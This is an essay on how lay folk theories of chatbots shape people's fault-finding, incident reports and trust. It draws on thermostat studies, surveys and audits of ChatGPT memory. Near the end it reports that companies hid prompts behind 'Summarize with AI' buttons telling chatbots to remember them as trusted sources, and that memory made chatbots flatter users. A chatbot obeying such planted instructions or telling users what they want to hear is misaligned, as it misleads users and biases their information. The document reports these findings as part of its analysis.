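# How lay beliefs about language models affect public fault-finding, incident reports and trust

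## Folk theories, chatbots and lay oversight

A chatbot is a computer program that replies in ordinary language to what people type or say. In February 2026, 49% of adults in the United States used one, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Few of these people have technical training in artificial intelligence (AI), so most rely on informal ideas of how a chatbot works, such as that it looks up its answers or learns from everything they tell it.

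The same people do much of the checking of chatbots, often without meaning to. They run into faults, try to explain them, complain, post screenshots, join organised tests and decide when to stop believing what they read. Lay or non-expert oversight is any such testing, rating, complaining, reporting or checking by people without technical training in AI. Someone who misunderstands how the system works may look for faults in the wrong place or blame the wrong part. But a misunderstanding does not always lead to a wrong action, and research on older household technology gives some idea of when it does.

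### Mental models and folk theories

A mental model is a person's internal picture of how a thing works, which the person uses to predict what the thing will do and to act on it. The picture does not have to match the actual mechanism. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos et al., 2026) gives the example of a refrigerator, whose controls anyone can work without understanding the thermodynamic cycle behind them. But a mental model does have to let the person predict the effects of hypothetical changes, such as roughly how turning the knob would affect the temperature of the milk.

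Popowski and her colleagues also tested whether a complicated mechanism makes a system hard to predict. They showed 1,250 participants a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, without telling them anything about the algorithm. Participants then guessed which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. They guessed well when the algorithm followed a concept that was coherent, that people recognise, and that people apply much as the algorithm does. When any of those conditions failed, the guesses were near chance, even for an algorithm that simply counted terms. Some of the predictable algorithms used large language models. The experiment shows that people can sometimes predict what a system will do without knowing how it works, but it does not show that they can predict chatbots, because ranking posts by one concept is a far narrower task than answering any request.

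A folk theory is a shared, informal and often partial mental model of how a technology works and why. This use of the term owes much to *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (Kempton, 1986), an anthropological study of household thermostats. Kempton called these theories "folk" because a group shares them and its members learn them from everyday experience and from each other. He called them "theories" because they consist of abstractions that apply to similar cases, yield predictions and guide behaviour. He contrasted them with institutionalised theories, which specialists acquire from scientific literature or controlled experiments.

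Experts can hold folk theories too. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, explains that "folk" describes the mode of explanation, whoever is speaking, and that one person can hold both informal and technical accounts. Lin's example is the phrase "stochastic parrots", which began as shorthand for a broad critique of language models, covering their scale, the origins of their data and the harms of synthetic text. It became a folk theory when people separated it from that argument and used it as a complete account of what these systems are. A computer scientist who remarks over dinner that a language model is only autocomplete is also using a folk theory in that moment.

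The word "theory" may also imply more consistency than people's beliefs have. Kempton noted an objection from the education researcher Andrea diSessa, who argued that seemingly coherent naive theories of physics are loose collections of small intuitions, each triggered by a familiar situation. Kempton thought his own interviews showed more connection than that, though he granted that the word might be too strong. The concern remains, because people who are asked in an interview how something works may make up an answer on the spot.

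### The thermostat as a valve

Kempton interviewed people in Michigan about home heating, first in 30 households and then in more depth with 12 people. He inferred two theories of how a thermostat works. According to the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the room temperature and switches the furnace on and off to keep the room near the setting. The furnace has one speed, so the setting determines only how long it runs. According to the valve theory, the dial works like a tap or a gas pedal, and a higher setting makes heat come out faster. The clearest valve theorist was a well-educated man in his thirties whom Kempton calls Bill. Bill described himself as ignorant about thermostats but gave a complete account of how one works. He said that in a cold house he might turn the dial up high to get a lot of hot air quickly, then turn it down after a while.

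Heating engineers consider the feedback theory simplified but essentially correct, and the valve theory wrong. Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory. This is a rough estimate based on his own 12 informants, the residents of 38 houses in Wales, and 43 college students in Massachusetts.

Suppose a room is at 15 degrees Celsius, its owner wants it at 20, and its simple one-speed furnace warms it by 2.5 degrees an hour. The furnace runs at full output whether the dial is set to 20 or 28, so the room reaches 20 after two hours either way. The owner sets the dial to 28 in the mistaken belief that this will warm the room faster. At a setting of 20, the furnace would switch off once the room reached 20, but at 28 it keeps running. If nobody touches the dial, the room keeps warming for at least another 3.2 hours (8 degrees at 2.5 an hour, and longer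 in practice because a warmer room loses heat faster). If the temperature outside is zero, holding the room at 28 then takes about 40% more heat than holding it at 20, because heat loss is proportional to the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures.

So the error does almost no harm beyond the bother of turning the dial down when the room feels right, but it wastes fuel if the owner forgets, goes out or falls asleep.

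But Kempton also pointed out several things that the valve theory gets right. Higher settings do use more fuel, although this is because more heat escapes through the walls, not because a valve opens wider. The theory also correctly predicts that turning the heating down at night saves energy. Someone who comes in from the cold will still feel chilly when the air reaches 20 degrees, because clothing, walls and furniture warm up more slowly than air, so heating the room above its normal temperature for a while does make them more comfortable. And in many houses the outlying rooms get cold in bad weather, so turning the dial up on a cold day helps, as a valve theorist would expect.

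The feedback theory misled some people. One woman told Kempton that her husband saw no saving in turning the heat down at night, since the furnace would only have to work harder to reheat the house in the morning. His theory of the thermostat was the better one, but he had no theory of how houses lose heat. Kempton feared that if the public adopted the feedback theory, people might lose their reason for turning the heat down at night, which would waste far more energy than forgotten dials did.

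The valve theory is thus a workable wrong theory, because it misdescribes the mechanism but is good enough to act on in some situations. Kempton rates it a little generously, though. A chilly person who holds the feedback theory can still choose a higher temperature for an hour, and a valve theorist could also reason that reheating the house in the morning cancels the night's saving. How well either theory works depends on what else the person believes. Kempton partly concedes this when he says that the feedback theory would work if people added a theory of heat loss to it, but he doubted that many would take the trouble.

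Kempton's evidence also has a gap that studies of chatbots must deal with. In automatic records of thermostat settings from 26 New Jersey townhouses, he found one household that changed its dial almost hourly, as a valve theorist might. He had never interviewed anyone in those houses, so he inferred the belief from the behaviour, and he pointed out that a family quarrel over the temperature could produce the same record. A later study with better instruments, *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial*, used a year of radiator settings from 47 flats to sort households by how much they handled the controls. About a quarter hardly touched them, so beliefs about the dial can have made little difference in those flats.

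### Hackers, viruses and home computers

A false theory about home computers can do more damage than one about thermostats, because people attack home computers. Wash (2010), in *Folk Models of Home Computer Security*, identified eight folk models among home users, four of viruses and four of hackers, and showed how people used them to decide which expert advice they could ignore.

Some of these models led people to take sound precautions while neglecting others. People who thought of a virus as a kind of badly made software that has to be downloaded before it can do anything were careful about what they downloaded, but saw little need for antivirus programs. Others believed that hackers go after "big fish", the rich and the important, and reasonably concluded that nobody would bother with them. But the premise was false, because the operators of botnets, networks of hijacked computers used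 to attack third parties, want ordinary machines in large numbers. Wash argued that botnets are hard to get rid of partly because they exploit such gaps, since people who do not see themselves as targets do not protect their machines.

Kauer, Günther and colleagues (2012), in *A Comparison of American and German Folk Models of Home Computer Security*, repeated Wash's interview study in Germany and found eleven folk models, eight of them similar to his.

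Wash and Rader (2011) write in *Influencing Mental Models of Security* that "sometimes even 'wrong' mental models produce good security decisions", and Wash did not conclude that users must learn to think like security experts. In a later survey of American internet users, reported in *Too Much Knowledge*, Wash and Rader (2015) found that many respondents held only weak beliefs about viruses and hackers, and that these people were the least likely to say they took protective measures. This suggests that having only weak beliefs may be worse than having a wrong theory, although the survey relied on self-reports and cannot show that weak beliefs caused the inaction. It is still a reason not to assume that removing a false theory without replacing it leaves a person better off.

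### Three questions to ask of a wrong theory

Knowing whether a folk theory is true is not enough to judge how well it serves the person who holds it. It also helps to ask in which situations it predicts well, in which direction it errs, and whether experience corrects it.

Range comes first because every wrong theory that works in some conditions fails in others. The valve theory works for day-to-day heating but fails when somebody leaves the dial at 28. The range can also change when the device does. *Thermostats mental models and physics* (2013), a personal blog post, points out that Kempton's thermostat records date from 1976 and that its author's own furnace has a modulating gas valve, which can vary how much gas the furnace burns. The valve theory is less wrong in a house like that. Companies change their chatbots much more often than households replace their furnaces, so a belief about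 a chatbot that was false last year may be roughly true now, or the other way round.

The direction of a folk theory's error matters because erring one way can do more harm than erring the other. People who hold the valve theory tend to use too much heat, which is wasteful but seldom dangerous. The "big fish" theory leads people to protect themselves too little. With a chatbot, the safer direction depends on the task. Someone who wrongly believes that company staff read every conversation will give away less private information, but may also fail to ask a necessary medical question because it is embarrassing.

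Experience can correct what people do without correcting the belief behind it. The owner of the room at 28 degrees notices the heat and turns the dial down. This doesn't refute the valve theory, because a valve opened too wide would also have made the room too hot. Bill had even heard his parents' furnace switching itself on and off at night, but he supposed that they had a more sophisticated system. While talking to Kempton, he worked out part of the feedback theory. Seven months later he said that he had forgotten it and had probably gone back to using the thermostat as before. Experience helps the owner of a hijacked computer even less, because the machine may seem to run normally while the attack harms a stranger, so nothing prompts the owner to change either the belief or the behaviour.

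### What a chatbot consists of

Judging a belief about chatbots in this way requires some knowledge of what chatbots actually are. Lin offers a minimal working model for this purpose that draws four distinctions between its parts.

A chatbot is built around a language model, which is essentially a very large set of numbers called weights. A company sets these weights by training the model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, a procedure uses an enormous body of text to adjust the weights so that, given any stretch of the text, the model assigns a high probability to the next token (a word or piece of a word). In the second, fine-tuning, the company adjusts the same weights further using examples of instructions with good responses. It also uses signals derived from people's preferences between replies, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ordinary conversation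 after training does not change the weights.

The public never uses a language model on its own. A chatbot is a whole product, made up of the model, a harness and sometimes filters. The harness is the software that assembles the model's input, sets its defaults and carries out its actions, such as running a web search. Filters are separate programs that check what goes in and what comes out. Lin first distinguishes how a language model was trained from how the system a company builds on it behaves. Lin reports that adding search results to the input of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, raised its factual accuracy on a test of questions about current facts by 32.6–49.0%, without any change to its weights.

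The second distinction is between what the language model has learned and any one reply it produces. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the harness draws one token according to those probabilities, a step known as sampling. Suppose three words could come next, with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. Two people who ask the same question will get different words 46% of the time. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens are drawn. Halving it from 1 to 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to about 91%, 7% and 2%, so the two people will differ only 17% of the time. Because replies vary, one good answer is weak evidence that the model is free of faults. If a fault turns up in one reply out of 20, a person who asks once has a 5% chance of seeing it, and a person who asks 20 times has a 64% chance.

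Information can be in three places. The weights hold a compressed and imperfect residue of the training text. The context is the limited amount of text that the language model receives for one reply, including any instructions, search results and earlier conversation. Stored memory consists of notes or past chats that the product keeps outside the language model and may insert into later contexts. If someone mentions a nut allergy on Monday and the chatbot allows for it in a new conversation on Thursday, the weights have not changed, and the product probably saved a note and put it back into the context.

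Lin's last distinction is between competence at a task and agency, meaning beliefs, desires and intentions. Lin also claims that present systems have no unified beliefs, human-like understanding or consciousness, but the distinction does not depend on this stronger claim. A person can leave open whether machines have minds and still not infer from a chatbot's well-phrased apology that it is sorry.

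From these distinctions Lin derives six common misconceptions, several of which come as a pair of opposites. Each has something true in it.

| Folk theory | What is true in it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| It is just autocomplete | Training starts with predicting the next token | Fine-tuning, tools and the harness change what the product can do |
| It gives the average of the internet | Pretraining favours common patterns | Rare patterns are in there too; bland replies usually come from settings and instructions |
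| It only repeats its training data | Language models do reproduce some passages word for word | Most replies recombine patterns from many sources |
| It remembers everything about me, or nothing | The weights are fixed and the context is limited, but a product may add stored memory | Where a particular piece of information sits, and who can reuse it |
| Fine-tuning is a removable filter over a neutral core | Separate filters exist, and companies can take some of them away | Fine-tuning changes the weights that also hold knowledge and skills |
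| It thinks like a human, or understands nothing | It does many tasks well without a human-like mind | Doing a task well is one matter and having beliefs or wishes is another |

The fifth is the least familiar, and Lin illustrates it with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model whose weights anyone can download. In the company's own app, filters interrupt or overwrite replies on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Running the model elsewhere avoids those filters, but some of the censorship is in the weights themselves, and outside groups have had to train the model further or edit its weights directly to reduce it. App users who get a refusal cannot tell whether the filters or the weights caused it. Outside researchers have much the same difficulty with products whose weights are secret.

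Lin's list is a conceptual analysis and doesn't measure how many people hold each view. Its standard also differs from Kempton's. Lin counts a claim as a misconception when it blurs one of the four distinctions and invites a mistaken inference, whether or not that inference leads to a bad decision. For example, the American Psychological Association tells authors that the organisation running a generative AI tool will probably have access to whatever they enter. Lin fairly objects that this wording lumps together products with quite different rules on storage and access. But the description, though crude, errs on the side of caution. An author who believes it will keep a confidential manuscript out of the chatbot, which is the right decision unless the author has checked the terms.

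### The steps of lay oversight

Lay oversight has five steps: a person probes the system, notices a fault, explains it, reports it and adjusts their trust. In practice, people often skip some of them. Suppose a chatbot gives someone the wrong closing time for a local clinic.

People's ideas about a system affect what they try when they probe it. Some probing is deliberate. In red-teaming, people try to make a system fail in order to find its faults, and in a user audit, ordinary users investigate harmful behaviour in a system they use. Far more often, people probe a system incidentally, while trying to find out something such as a clinic's closing time. Someone who assumes that the chatbot reads the time off the clinic's website has no reason to ask twice, whereas someone who knows that chatbots sample their answers, and so can answer the same question differently, might. Shared theories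 can therefore reduce coverage, the share of a system's faults that a group of testers can be expected to find, because a hundred people with the same theory may all try the same few things.

People can notice a chatbot's error only if they have something to compare its answer with. A wrong closing time reads as smoothly as a right one, so a person may learn it was wrong only when they arrive and find the shop closed. If they had gone in the morning, they would not have noticed the error.

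Under the working model, the wrong answer could have several explanations. The weights may reflect an old timetable. A search may have put an outdated page into the context, or stored memory may have supplied a note about a different town. The chatbot may also have sampled an unlikely answer that it would not give again. Someone relying on a folk theory tends to settle on one cause immediately, such as that the website is wrong or that the chatbot lied. This affects what the person does next, since someone who blames the website will complain to the clinic.

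A report can concern a flaw or an incident. A flaw is a set of conditions or a behaviour that allows a system to violate a stated or implied policy, whether or not anyone has been harmed. An incident is a real event in which an AI system contributed to harm, loss or a policy violation, such as when a patient misses treatment because a chatbot gave the wrong time. People can accurately describe what they typed and how the system responded even if they are wrong about the cause. But a mistaken theory may lead them to leave out a detail that seemed irrelevant, such as an earlier conversation or a memory feature that was switched on.

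Last, the person relies on the chatbot more or less than before. Trust is calibrated when people rely on a system more where it is right and less where it is wrong. After the locked door, one person might stop asking about opening hours, another might give up on chatbots altogether, and a third might blame bad luck and keep using them as before. The first response fits the evidence best, though one error is not much to go on. The new level of trust then affects the earlier steps the next time. Someone who believes that the chatbot always looks things up, and so never checks its answers, is unlikely to notice the errors that would count against that belief.

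## Beliefs about where answers come from and what is remembered

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 US adults about AI. When asked how a tool like ChatGPT answers a question, 45% said that it looks up the exact answer in a database. Only 28% chose the answer closest to how these tools work, that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Another 21% thought that it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% that a human in the background writes each reply.

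The institute's report focused on attitudes to AI, but the institute also released the full dataset, which Mishra (2026) used in *How do people think AI works?* to examine what people understood. Most respondents (86%) knew that chatbots write text and answer questions. Regular users were no better than everyone else at identifying how chatbots produce answers, with 27% choosing word prediction and 44% choosing the database. Frequent use therefore does not seem to teach people much about this process.

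A separate question was about how AI systems learn to write. Here 39% correctly answered that the systems read huge amounts of text, while 33% thought that programmers wrote down rules and 23% that people typed in answers to millions of questions. The results of the two questions imply that at least 11% of respondents knew that AI learned from text but did not think that it predicts words when it answers. These views are compatible, because someone can suppose that the AI stored the text it read and now looks up answers in it.

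### How wrong is the database answer?

Part of the 45% may come from how the question was asked. The four shares add up to 100%, which suggests that people with no opinion had to pick an answer. If they picked evenly at random, they made up at most 24% of the sample, because only 6% chose the human writer. Excluding them would still leave at least 39% of the full sample choosing the database. But people who guess tend to prefer answers that sound plausible, so the share who actually believe the database explanation could be lower.

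Single words in the answer options also matter. A person who has watched ChatGPT work through a hard problem may object to the word "guessing". The word "exact" makes the database answer false, because even a chatbot with a search tool writes its own reply. If the option had been "looks up information", many of the people who chose it would have been partly right.

People who think chatbots look up their answers would be more right now than a few years ago, because chatbots often do search the web. In OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 announcement about ChatGPT's memory, the sample replies link to the websites of restaurants and wildlife parks for their opening hours. The language model writes such a reply from pages that the software around it has fetched, so someone who says that ChatGPT looked up the opening hours has correctly identified an important step. The survey's correct answer,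 word prediction, leaves out that step, and someone who knew only that answer would have no reason to click on the links.

A better survey would ask people what they expect ChatGPT to do, such as whether it would give the same answer to the same question twice, whether it could name a book that does not exist, and whether it could report yesterday's football results. The database theory and the word-prediction theory imply different answers to the first two questions, and the answer to the third depends on whether the product has a search tool. The responses would also show whether people act on the theory they pick from a list.

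Mishra reasonably suspects that the database belief leads people to trust chatbots too much, but the survey figures do not establish the link. In a March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), only 21% of Americans thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, while 76% thought they could trust it only some of the time or hardly ever. If both polls describe the same public, more than half of the people who hold the database belief must be outside that 21%. They may think the database contains many mistakes.

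The survey's question about hallucination, the usual term for a chatbot making things up, has a similar problem because it tests vocabulary. A person can know that chatbots invent facts without knowing the term. About half of respondents (51%) knew what it meant, while 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind and 18% that too many questions overwhelm it. These results do not establish Mishra's conclusion that half the public does not know that AI can make things up. Non-users scored slightly higher than users, at 52% to 49%, but the gap is too small to be meaningful given the whole sample's margin of error of 3.2 percentage points.

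### How people arrive at these ideas

Focus groups can show where people's ideas about chatbots come from, which fixed survey answers cannot. In the focus groups held for *Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026), laypeople discussed how generative AI chatbots work. Their folk theories covered where a chatbot gets its knowledge, how it uses that knowledge, what characteristics it has, and what users can expect from it. Participants formed these theories by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", reasoning from their experience of using chatbots, and comparing chatbots with familiar objects. The study also found that the theories shaped people's strategies for dealing with chatbots.

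The term "machine learning" could lead people to think that a chatbot learns during every conversation, although ordinary conversation does not change the model's weights. People are also likely to compare chatbots with search engines, because they use chatbots mainly to search for information, as Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026) reports from the Pew survey. That comparison could mislead them about where answers come from. When a chatbot brings up something from last week, users may guess wrongly how its memory works.

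Memory can also spoil an answer that the chatbot looked up correctly. In an example from OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a user asks for takeaway places that are still open tonight. An older version of the memory system supplies an outdated note that the user is in Singapore, so the reply lists all-night restaurants there, with links, although the user is back home in California. Someone who thinks of ChatGPT as a database would check the opening hours, perhaps find them correct, and still not know why the answer was useless.

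### What people think a chatbot remembers

For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 Chinese users, most of them young and well educated, using ChatGPT's memory feature as the main example. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, fetches stored text and adds it to the model's context. They sorted the answers into four mental models, though the fourth is really the lack of a model.

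The first was that memory lasts only as long as one conversation. Some people who believed this started a new chat whenever ChatGPT got stuck on a bad instruction. This often works because a new chat begins with a new context, but it fails if the product has saved the instruction as a note. The belief is also a poor guide to privacy. Zhang and colleagues argue that it gives people a false sense of security and makes them more likely to disclose sensitive information, though they infer this from the belief and did not measure what people disclosed.

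Other participants thought memory adds their conversations to the training data, so a private remark might enter the model and reach strangers. One worried that data was "being used for training from the very beginning". These participants confused stored memory with the model's weights, but their worry has some basis. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user turns off a setting.

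A third group described memory as something the system produces. In the simplest version, ChatGPT stacks the earlier dialogue on top of each new question, which is a fair description of context within one chat. A software engineering student gave the most elaborate version and supposed that ChatGPT analyses the conversation, extracts the points worth remembering and stores them separately. This was close to how ChatGPT's saved memories worked.

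The remaining answers showed little knowledge of the memory feature. One participant thought it meant uploading documents. An AI researcher had never used it. Another person had switched it on but never opened the page that shows what it has stored.

Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026), in *AI Never Forgets*, interviewed 20 ChatGPT users and asked them to compare its memory with a person's. The users described ChatGPT's memory as unforgetting, detailed, accurate and without emotion. Yet most of them were unpleasantly surprised when they learned what it had remembered about them. Perhaps people who say that ChatGPT remembers everything are repeating a common idea about computers and have not applied it to their own chats.

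Beliefs about memory also depend on who people think receives their information. In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 21 participants booked a hotel in New York using two chatbots. Google's Gemini searched for rooms through another Google service, and ChatGPT searched through the travel company Expedia. Participants then drew diagrams of where they thought their information went. Their drawings and explanations fell into four mental models, which differed in the role they gave the chatbot. In one, the chatbot represented its parent company.

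Participants had complicated ideas of how the all-Google arrangement worked and a simple, consistent idea of how the two-company one did. They trusted the two-company arrangement more, although it sent personal details to an additional firm. Wang and colleagues found this striking because people usually trust services from a single company more. But the study had only one example of each arrangement, so participants' opinions of Google may explain the difference. Participants also entered made-up personal details through a shared account and stopped before submitting the booking, so they risked nothing of their own.

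### What ChatGPT actually saved

Two audits let us compare these beliefs with real records. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied chat histories donated by 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States. The users requested their histories under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. The researchers looked for the records that ChatGPT creates whenever it saves a memory, and traced each one back to the user's message that prompted it. They found 2,050 memories from 65 of the 80 users.

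Dash and colleagues searched the messages for words such as "remember", "save" and "note that" to find out whether users had asked for these memories. Only 84 messages, or 4%, contained such a request. As far as this method could detect, ChatGPT had created the other 96% of memories without being asked. The method would miss a request phrased in other words, and it might count a message about a trip to the store as a request.

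A larger audit, Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, reached a similar result by another method. It used a language model to label 12,112 memories from 766 users in several countries, and only 0.6% showed any sign that the user had asked for them. OpenAI says the saved-memory system relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember something. The audits suggest that these instructions accounted for very few saved memories.

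Garimella estimated that about 65% of the memories ChatGPT saved contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working style. But 5.8% identified other people, such as a user's children or colleagues, who had no way of knowing this, and two contained working credentials that users had pasted in when asking for help. Dash and colleagues classified 28% of the memories they studied as containing personal data in the legal sense, and 52% as containing psychological information, such as a fear of failing in a career decision. A language model did this classification too, and it agreed with human annotators about personal data in 74% of sampled cases, so the percentages are approximate.

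The belief that ChatGPT "never forgets" fits the records poorly. Users sent 22,971 messages in the conversations where it saved something, and fewer than one in ten of those messages led to a memory. The share would be even lower if the count included conversations where it saved nothing. The belief that its memory is accurate fits the records better, since 84% of the memories came directly from what the user had said.

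Both audits counted saved memories, which are only part of what ChatGPT can now draw on. OpenAI introduced saved memories in April 2024, so people who believed earlier that year that ChatGPT forgot everything between chats were right. People who believed that the list of saved memories showed everything it remembered were right until April 2025, when OpenAI added a background process that builds up further memories from past chats. In June 2026, OpenAI began replacing the older system with an expanded version of that process.

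### A deleted chat comes back

Suppose a woman asks ChatGPT how to tell her manager that she is pregnant, then deletes the chat. Three weeks later, in a new chat, she asks for a weekend walk near her home, and ChatGPT recommends a gentle route "since you're pregnant".

What should have happened depends on where ChatGPT kept the fact. According to another OpenAI help page, *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat disappears from the user's account at once, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. The exceptions to permanent deletion cover security, legal duties and chats already separated from the account. But OpenAI stores saved memories separately, so deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory made from it. The fact could also be in another chat, an archived chat, an uploaded file or a connected email account.

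| Her theory | What she expects after deleting the chat | What she tests next | Privacy fault she might find | Privacy fault she would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It remembers everything | The fact will come back whatever she does | Nothing, or she asks the company for a copy of her data | The company has kept records longer than it promised | A deletion that failed, since she expected no better |
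| It remembers nothing | The fact cannot come back | Whether she mentioned it in the new chat, or someone else used her account | Information that openly carries over between chats | A saved note that affects replies without appearing in them |
| It keeps information in several layers | The fact may come back if a copy survives somewhere | Each place where there could be a copy | A fact that returns after she has removed every copy | A delete button that leaves copies behind, since she knows that this is normal |

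The first theory, though it may seem the safest, discourages her from deleting the saved memory, which would probably solve her problem. One of Zhang's participants held something like this theory, doubting that a memory deleted on screen also disappeared from the company's database. The theory also makes her less likely to report a real failure. In *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026), the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) describes a July 2025 finding by Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, that chatbots sometimes deleted memories on request and at other times brought deleted ones back. Someone who believes that deletion never works would see nothing worth reporting when a deleted memory came back.

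The woman who thinks ChatGPT remembers nothing reacts most strongly, because the reply directly contradicts her belief. She is likely to notice that something is wrong, but she may blame the wrong thing. If she concludes that the delete button is broken, she is right that the fact is still stored but wrong about the chat, which was deleted.

With the layered account, she can run a proper test. She first looks under the reply for a "Sources" list, which may show the saved memory, chat or email that contributed to it. OpenAI warns that this list may not show every factor and that the summary of what ChatGPT remembers may also be incomplete, so the fact may still be stored even if neither shows it. Choosing "Don't mention this again" would not remove the fact, because that option leaves the original source in place. She has to delete the saved memory and every other copy she can find, then allow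 for the delay before the deletion takes effect.

Asking ChatGPT "Do you remember that I'm pregnant?" in an ordinary chat is a poor way to check whether it worked, because the question repeats the fact and may create a new memory. A temporary chat does not create or update memories unless she saves it, and she can choose whether it uses existing ones. So she could ask for a weekend walk in ten temporary chats that use her memories and in ten that don't, without mentioning the pregnancy. If the pregnancy comes up only in the first ten, a copy probably remains. If it comes up in both sets, the likelier cause is the wording of her question, such as a request for a route with plenty of toilets.

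Asking ten times is worthwhile because ChatGPT does not use its memories in every reply, so a single question could easily miss a surviving copy. If the fact still comes up a month after she has removed every copy she can find, she has good evidence that deletion failed, although the cause could still be a file or email she forgot.

Knowing the layers could also make her too forgiving. Most people who press "delete" on a conversation about a pregnancy expect the product to stop using what they said in it. A product that keeps using it may be working as its help page describes, but the design still leads people to expose information they meant to remove. Someone who didn't know about saved memories would be more likely to complain about that, and the complaint would be justified.

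### Which theories are good enough?

These beliefs, like the thermostat theories, can be judged by their range, the direction of their errors and whether experience corrects them.

The belief that a chatbot "remembers nothing" is accurate, at least for ordinary replies, in a temporary chat with personalisation switched off, but it is wrong under many people's normal settings. The belief that it "remembers everything" describes OpenAI's records fairly well, since the company keeps ordinary chats until the user deletes them, but it greatly overstates how much information is available to the language model when it replies. *Understanding How ChatGPT Handles Context Across Conversations*, a discussion on OpenAI's user forum, points out that older details can drop out of the context even within one long chat. The database theory is most accurate when the chatbot has searched the web and least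 accurate when it answers from its weights alone, though the two kinds of answer can look much the same.

It is safer to overestimate a chatbot's memory when privacy is at stake, and to underestimate it when a good answer depends on something the user said earlier, as it often does with health questions. Several of Zhang's participants left out identity numbers, bank details or unpublished research, which was sensible whatever they believed about the mechanism. But a man who told ChatGPT in the spring that he takes a blood thinner may ask in the autumn whether he can take a certain painkiller, and not mention the blood thinner because he assumes ChatGPT remembers it. If nothing puts that fact into the context, the reply cannot take it into account.

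Experience corrects these beliefs unevenly. A visible surprise like the pregnancy remark is strong evidence that a model remembers something, and each time it forgets, users have evidence that it doesn't remember everything. But forgetting can also be a fault, as it was when a coding assistant became forgetful in 2026, and users who expect no memory have no reason to report it.

Users cannot see much of memory's influence. CJR describes research at MIT and Penn State, based on the interactions of 38 people, in which memory made chatbots more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear and to match news updates to their political views. A person who thinks that answers come from a database would assume that everyone gets the same one. Some memories do not come from the user. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers identified more than 50 prompts that 31 companies had placed behind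 "Summarize with AI" buttons, instructing the chatbot to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend its products first. Someone who clicked one of these buttons and later received a biased recommendation would have no reason to suspect a memory, whichever of these theories they held, unless they looked through what the chatbot had saved.

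## Beliefs about the chatbot's mind and intentions

People also explain a chatbot's behaviour by what they think it wants or intends, saying that it lied, that it is trying to please them, or that it meant no harm. Such explanations can predict behaviour well even when nobody knows whether the system has a mind. The philosopher Daniel Dennett explained why, most fully in *The Intentional Stance* (1987).

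### Three ways to predict a system

Dennett distinguished three strategies for predicting what a thing will do, which he called stances. Someone taking the physical stance predicts from the thing's material and the laws of physics. Someone taking the design stance ignores the material and assumes that the thing will do what its makers built it to do, as most people do with an alarm clock. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what such an agent would believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants.

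Chess computers are Dennett's best-known example. An opponent can predict a computer's next move by assuming that it wants to win and knows the position, and then looking for its best moves. Nobody could predict the move from the currents in the computer's circuits, and working through the program line by line would take far too long. Predicting from the intentional stance is riskier than predicting from the design stance, because the prediction goes wrong not only if the machine is broken but also if it works as built and still plays badly.

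A chess player can predict a computer's moves by assuming it wants to win, without deciding whether it feels any such wish. This works because programmers made the program select moves that lead to wins, so it behaves much as something that wanted to win would. Dennett went further and held that a system has beliefs if this strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and in rich detail. Many philosophers disagree, but a chess player can use the strategy without taking a side.

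Suppose a chatbot praises a weak business plan. Its user may think that it wants to please (an intentional explanation) or that its training on people's preferences between replies favoured agreeable ones (a design explanation). Either way, the user should expect praise for the next plan too. But the design explanation also gives reason to expect that the chatbot flatters everybody, and that scolding it won't affect the next conversation unless the product stores the scolding as a memory.

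### How many people think chatbots are conscious?

Colombatto and Fleming (2024), in *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, asked 300 people in the United States whether ChatGPT could have subjective experiences such as feelings and sensations. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (clearly does not have conscious experiences) to 100 (clearly does). The 67% who chose 2 or more were counted as thinking it at least possible. This is a much weaker claim than Live Science's headline, *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*.

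In a follow-up study, *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 Americans the same question in the summer of 2024. This time 57% answered above the lowest point, but the median answer was 6, so half the participants were at or very near "clearly does not".

Surveys find that few people are convinced that sentient AI already exists. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024 how likely it was that some AI system already had subjective experience. The median answers were 5% for the public and 1% for the researchers. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) asked a representative US sample in late 2024 whether sentient robots or AIs exist, and 17% said yes, 45% said no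 and 38% were not sure.

Pauketat and her colleagues also surveyed people on Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. Only 11% of them said yes and 25% were unsure, although they had more experience with AI. Colombatto and colleagues also recruited their 410 participants through Prolific, so their results may understate how many Americans think ChatGPT is conscious. All these answers date from 2023 and 2024, and opinions of today's chatbots may differ.

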